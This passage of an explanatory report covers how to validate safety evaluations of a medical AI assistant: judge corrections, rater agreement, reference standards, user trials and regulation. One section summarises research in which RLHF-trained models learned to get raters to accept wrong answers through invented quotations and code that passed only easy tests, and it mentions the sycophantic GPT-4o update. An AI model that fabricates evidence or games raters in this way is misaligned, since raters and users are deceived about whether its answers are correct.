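The Rogan–Gladen correction can be more accurate than prediction-powered inference if the physicians' labels come from a different set of replies. Suppose the company fixes the assistant, which lowers the true unsafe rate from 10% to 2%, but reuses the old labels to correct the judge. The judge now flags 6.5% of replies. Prediction-powered inference still subtracts 2.5 points and gives 4%, twice the true rate, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction for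 this reason in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

But it works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and a new model may make errors that are harder to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested this on biology questions. One judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.53 for answers by the model Qwen 2.5 but 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The safest course for the health company is to have physicians label a new random sample for each version and use the tuned estimator. The same labels also show whether the judge's errors have changed.

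### AI judges that agree with each other

AI judges can agree with each other much more than with human raters, so checking one AI judge against another, which needs no human labels, can be misleading. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), human annotators and AI judges labelled 90 astronomy research questions according to whether later papers had answered them. Two recent judges from different companies, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave 67 of the 90 questions the same label, a kappa of 0.60. The five AI judges' kappas with a professional annotation team ranged from only 0.17 to 0.26. The professional team's kappa with a non-expert was also low, at 0.17.

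Mao mainly blames the labels, which even careful people applied differently. With only two sets of human labels, one from a non-expert, the study can't show how large the gap usually is. Still, agreement between the two AI judges would have made the labels look more than three times as reliable as the human comparison did.

A vote among AI judges may therefore add little. For *MeditronFO*, the majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.56 with clinicians' unanimous preferences, slightly below the best single judge's 0.58. Combining judges' scores with a model trained on human ratings can work better. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, did this for dialogue and improved correlation with human ratings by about 30%.

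### Scores that change between runs

An AI judge can also give different verdicts when it is run again on the same input. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each with the same prompt and settings. When the judges checked summaries for factual errors, Krippendorff's alpha between runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79, depending on the judge. When they compared chatbot conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases.

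Turning off the random sampling of words makes a judge more repeatable but not more accurate. For the steadiest judge, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on the summaries was 79.4% in a typical run, 79.2% without sampling and 80.6% for the majority of three runs. These judges are old, but newer ones are still inconsistent, though less so. When Mao reran GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero, 3% to 7% of its labels for whether a question had been answered changed. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning had a larger effect, with a kappa of 0.68 between the two sets of labels. The company should therefore store the judge's exact version, prompt and settings with every score, and repeat some of the scoring to measure how much the results vary.

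### Letting raters choose several answers

Validation can select the wrong judge if the rating form allows only one answer when several are reasonable. Suppose physicians label 100 replies. On 60 the answer is clear. On the other 40 they consider both "unsafe" and "acceptable" reasonable, but choose "acceptable" because they must pick one. Judge X gets all 60 clear replies right and marks the other 40 "unsafe". Judge Y gets 15 of the clear replies wrong and marks the other 40 "acceptable". Y agrees with the physicians' labels on 85% of replies and X on only 60%, so Y would be selected, even though X never gave an answer that the physicians considered wrong.

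Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, using five commercial models to rate the toxicity of text. The usual validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. Existing datasets typically record only one choice per rater, so the researchers used a statistical model to relate that choice to all the answers a rater would accept. The 34% figure therefore depends on their assumptions and may differ for health advice.

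The company can avoid this guesswork by letting both physicians and the judge select every label they consider reasonable, or by adding an option for "either label is reasonable". It then has to decide how to treat replies that could reasonably get either label. For a filter that blocks dangerous advice, it might count a reply as unsafe if at least a fifth of physicians include "unsafe" among their answers, and choose the judge that best reproduces those decisions.

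## What labels cannot show in high-stakes use

The company could have careful raters, a well-tested AI judge and a narrow confidence interval, and still be wrong about how safe its assistant is. Raters may not recognise a dangerous reply, or experts may agree on something false. Users may misunderstand good advice. The replies users get later may also differ from the ones raters saw.

### Wrong answers that convince raters

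Training a model on raters' approval may teach it to make errors that raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now very old. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method described earlier, in which a second model predicts raters' choices.

In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to check each answer against the story. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues knew which answers were right because other people had worked out the answers to the story questions without a time limit, and each programming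 problem came with about 34 tests.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Answers like those that Chatbot Arena users preferred | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions | Arguments like those that earlier human judges had believed | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

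Training barely increased the number of correct answers, but raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the second setting, raters misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. Raters kept up their effort, with readers using their full three minutes before and after the model was trained and students spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Those programs were hard to read but passed the few tests a student had time to write. The story models supported wrong answers with invented quotations, which raters found more convincing after training.

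Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, doubt that ordinary training would teach models to mislead people. They found that the original study's code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable for the model in training. The model that scored its answers never saw the stories. Under those conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but has little chance of giving correct ones. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings. Wen's team, which ran the original study, told them that the missing text was part of a realistic set-up, although the original paper does not mention it.

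This criticism is about what caused the misleading answers, and it makes the study weak evidence of how often normal training produces them. The ratings are still good evidence that attentive, educated people can accept most of the wrong answers they see when the arguments are persuasive and time is short. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how that can happen.

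### Judging research that nobody has done

Some judgements have no answer to look up, unlike questions about a story, which anyone with enough time can answer correctly. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Nobody had carried out the research, so the only standard was the opinion of other researchers.

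Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues took one researcher's preference between two proposals and checked how often the researchers in the other pair shared it, compared with the 50% agreement expected from guessing.

| Preferences included | Agreement before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
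| Only those of strongly confident researchers | 59% | 68% |

The final test used only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. The best AI model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of them.

The 77% that Baig and colleagues call the accuracy of expert humans is the rate at which experts agree on pairs chosen to be clear. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and researchers make independent mistakes. Two researchers who are each right 87% of the time would then agree on 77% of pairs, and two who are each right 62% of the time would agree on 53%. If researchers share a preference for fashionable topics, they could agree just as often but be right less often.

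An AI model sorted the recorded discussions by cause of disagreement. In about a third of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know of earlier work, or both found the text confusing. More time could fix many of these. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, which a commenter on *TASTE* on the website LessWrong said was too little for a considered opinion. But 44% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave or different views of what makes research valuable. Somebody would have to do the research to settle the disagreements about how AI systems would behave.

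### Giving raters better help

The discussions in *TASTE* didn't raise agreement overall, although they made strong confidence a better sign that others would agree. Help seems to work better when it gives raters facts they can check. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that people answering questions about stories they could not read were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after reading a debate between two AI models arguing for opposite answers. The debaters could quote the story, and the screen showed which quotations were genuine. The raters in Wen's experiment had no such tool, so an invented quotation could fool anyone who didn't have time to search for it.

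AI critiques can also help, but they introduce new errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique computer code. The model found more faults than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported faults that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many faults as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

For the health assistant, a useful tool might show a medicine's official leaflet next to every dose in a reply. The company can test the tool by giving it to a random half of the raters, having both halves rate replies that its physician panel has already judged, and comparing their sensitivity and specificity. Most of those replies should be acceptable, because a tool that led raters to reject every reply would look excellent if tested only on dangerous ones.

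### What counts as the right answer in medicine

Extra time and better tools help raters reach the best opinion they can, but that opinion may still be wrong. Medical researchers have several kinds of reference standard to choose from. Suppose the company wants to know whether its assistant handles chest pain correctly:

| Reference standard | How the company would use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
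| One expert | A cardiologist reads the conversation and decides whether it describes an emergency | Another cardiologist might decide differently |
| A panel | Three cardiologists vote or discuss the case | They may share a mistaken belief |
| A test or the later course of the illness | Blood tests or the next month's records show whether the user had a heart attack | Many users never have the test, and treatment can change the course |
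| Patient outcomes | The company compares deaths and needless hospital visits among people with and without the assistant | The comparison needs many people and takes a long time |

Each row depends less on opinion than the one above it, but none removes opinion completely. Even a biopsy has to be interpreted by a pathologist. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance, which fell to 48% for atypia, a borderline abnormality. Psychiatrists have no biopsy for depression. In trials of the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, the kappa for major depression was 0.28, even with structured criteria. To judge a reply about depression, the company may never have anything better than a panel.

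Outcomes are also a poor guide to individual replies. A user may be fine the day after the assistant wrongly tells them to ignore chest pain, and another may die after excellent advice. The outcomes of thousands of users can show whether the assistant does more good than harm, but physicians still have to find the replies that need fixing. The company can also choose the wrong outcome to measure, as the designers of the hospital software did when they measured need by cost.

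### Known diagnoses and simulated patients

Microsoft evaluated its diagnostic system MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using the established diagnoses as the reference standard. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the evaluation, in which a physician or an AI system starts with a short summary and has to ask questions and order tests. A separate AI model holds the full record and reveals a finding only when asked for it. The evaluation compares the final diagnosis with the published one and adds up the cost of the visits and tests.

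*Science* published a newer study of the system, MAI-DxO, in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that physicians without reference materials solved only 22% of the journal cases. The physicians' score therefore depended heavily on whether they could use these materials.

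A published diagnosis is a strong standard because a persuasive argument for the wrong disease gets no credit. But the comparison leaves out the specialists and teams who would normally handle such cases, as Park points out. Every patient also had an illness worth writing about that doctors had eventually identified, so a high score can't show how often the system would order invasive tests for someone with a cold. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

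Using real patient records makes a test somewhat more like practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study that included real cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission, and the model matched and often outperformed doctors. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the researchers could not learn whether the model's advice would have changed their care.

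### Expert ratings and what happened afterwards

Researchers can rarely compare thousands of expert ratings with later events. Forecasting tournaments allow it because people write down their predictions and reasons, and the outcomes are eventually known. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a tournament about world events that ran from 2011 to 2015. Other forecasters had rated the written reasons for usefulness on a five-point scale, with a checklist of good forecasting habits, but had not seen the predicted probabilities.

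Across 5,190 explanations with at least three ratings each, an explanation's average rating correlated at only 0.07 with its forecast's accuracy. The rating correlated at 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count), although forecasts with longer explanations were no more accurate. Raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, even though it was the strongest sign of a poor forecast in the same analysis. This pattern resembles the crowd workers' trust in confident chatbot replies, but these raters had practical experience and had made forecasts on the same questions.

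The 0.07 makes the ratings look worse than they are. Chance affects outcomes, so a forecaster who correctly gives events an 80% probability will still seem wrong one time in five. When Karvetski and colleagues averaged the results for forecasters with at least ten rated explanations, the correlation between ratings and accuracy rose to 0.40. They also had an AI model score the explanations for dozens of reasoning patterns, then combined those scores into one. The combined score's correlation with accuracy was 0.23 for single forecasts and 0.50 for forecasters. It had an advantage over the human raters because the researchers had chosen its weights using results from earlier seasons.

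In a second dataset, where raters judged how helpful each of 42,809 explanations was, human ratings predicted accuracy slightly better than the AI-based score for single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16) but worse for forecasters (0.33 against 0.46). Expert ratings therefore contain information about accuracy, but the amount varies a good deal between settings. The health company can use the earlier test of predictive validity to find out how much its own labels contain. It should also check whether raters favour long replies.

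### Good answers that do not help the user

A label describes a reply, but a user has to ask the right question, understand the answer and act on it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this whole process in a randomised trial. They asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in medical scenarios. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the answers. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any other source, such as a search engine.

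| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. Some participants left out important symptoms, and the chatbots often failed to ask about them. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, but many participants did not include it in their final answer. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two people described the symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage in similar terms, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

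Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with AI models that played patients. The models did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to real people's results. A simulation like Microsoft's, where every question gets a clear and complete answer, may have the same problem.

There are good reasons not to apply this trial's percentages to the health company's assistant. The chatbots date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking questions. The participants were healthy people playing a part, who might have paid more attention to chest pain of their own. But physicians' labels still can't substitute for testing with users, because a physician may understand a reply that a frightened parent does not. The company can repeat the Oxford design on a smaller scale for each major version, with scenarios that have known answers and a group that uses a search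 engine instead of the assistant.

### Users and conversations that change

The company's random sample describes last month's users. If the mix of users changes, the unsafe rate can change while the assistant stays the same. In the earlier example, 8% of replies to adults asking about themselves were unsafe, compared with 28% of replies to parents of infants, who received one reply in ten. If an outbreak of measles raised the parents' share to three in ten, the overall rate would rise from 10% to:

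0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 28% = 14%

The company can calculate this from its existing labels as long as parents keep asking the same kinds of questions. They probably won't during an outbreak, and then the company needs new labels. Users may also ask riskier questions as they come to trust the assistant.

Long conversations are harder to sample because most evaluations judge one reply at a time. If 0.5% of replies are unsafe and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has a 22% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. But failures may cluster, since an assistant that has accepted a user's false belief in one reply may build on it in the next. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. The company should have raters read some complete conversations, chosen so that long ones are well represented.

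### Outcomes that only some cases reveal

Using outcomes instead of opinions as labels creates another problem when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone sees. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. For example, a bank learns whether people repay their loans only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them.

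Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants on bail, and 105 of them, or 15%, fail to return. Nobody knows how many of the 300 detained defendants would have failed to return, so if the judges had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 10.5% to 40.5%.

Now suppose the judges detained people who seemed drunk or agitated in court, and that 40% of them would have failed to return if released. A program that has only the written records can't distinguish them from the people the judges released, so it predicts a 15% failure rate for everybody. That prediction is exactly right when tested on the released defendants. But if a court relied on it and released all 1,000 defendants, 225 of them (22.5%) would fail to return, made up of 105 of the 700 the judges released and 120 of the 300 they detained.

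Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a partial solution in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It works only where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that different judges see similar defendants. Say a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict one releases 700. The researchers take the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all known, and let the program choose 200 to detain. They compare the remaining 700 with the strict judge's 700. If fewer of the program's 700 fail to return to court, it has chosen better than the strict judge. The comparison can't show what would happen if the program released more people than the lenient judge did.

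The health company has the same problem if it learns outcomes only from hospitals. It will hear about users who went to the emergency department, including those the assistant sent there needlessly. Users the assistant told to stay at home may recover, go to another hospital or die, and the company may never find out. It can phone a random sample of them a week later, although the sickest may be the least likely to answer.

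### Evidence from real use

The company can learn some things only by trying the assistant in a real service. The safest way to begin is silent running, in which the assistant works alongside an existing service but nobody acts on its answers. For example, it could receive the same information as the nurses on a telephone advice line. The company would see how it handles real calls and how often it disagrees with the nurses, without putting callers at risk.

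But silent running can't show how callers would respond to the assistant. Its labels are also selective. If a nurse tells a caller to stay at home and the assistant would have sent them to hospital, there may be no test to show which was right. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), Microsoft plans to compare MAI-DxO's recommendations with those of doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess. This would test the system on ordinary patients instead of famous cases, but would not by itself show that patients benefit.

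A randomised trial can show that, because the only systematic difference between the groups is whether people had access to the assistant. It measures all the effects together, including those of bad questions and ignored advice. The main obstacle is size. If serious harm affects 0.5% of people without the assistant and 0.25% with it, a trial needs about 9,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time the trial ends, the company may have replaced the version tested. The result then applies to the new version only if the two behave alike, which the company would have to check with labels.

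In a staged release, the company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a fault that the tests missed. But if a fault harms one user in 10,000, a first group of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no case. The company should choose the first group at random, because volunteers tend to be more confident with technology.

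Incident reports from users and doctors can reveal dangers that nobody thought to put in the guideline, but they are a poor measure of how often harm occurs, because most people who are harmed don't report it. If reports double in a month, the assistant may have become more dangerous, but it may also have gained users or appeared in the news. The company should have physicians investigate each serious report, then search the assistant's other conversations for the same fault and label a random sample of those conversations to estimate how common it is.

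### What regulators ask for

Laws on AI accuracy mostly require developers to choose and justify their own measurements. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The provider must also monitor the system after release and report serious incidents. The act sets no minimum sensitivity and doesn't specify whose judgement counts as correct.

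High-risk systems include software for deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Under the original timetable, the rules would apply to the first group from August 2026 and to the second from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An assistant that gives only general health information may not count as a medical device, because the classification depends mainly on the purpose its maker states.

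The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before sale, has issued non-binding guidance on reference standards. A January 2025 draft on devices that use AI asks makers to describe how they established the correct answers and to report results for relevant groups of patients with confidence intervals. FDA guidance from 2007 on diagnostic tests reserves the words "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard in the strict sense of the best available method. If a maker compares its test with anything else, it should report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", even though the arithmetic is the same. By that rule, the rater who caught 80 of the 100 replies that the panel called unsafe has a sensitivity of 80% only if the panel is the best available way to establish that a reply is unsafe. Otherwise, the company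 should report that the rater had 80% positive percent agreement with the panel.
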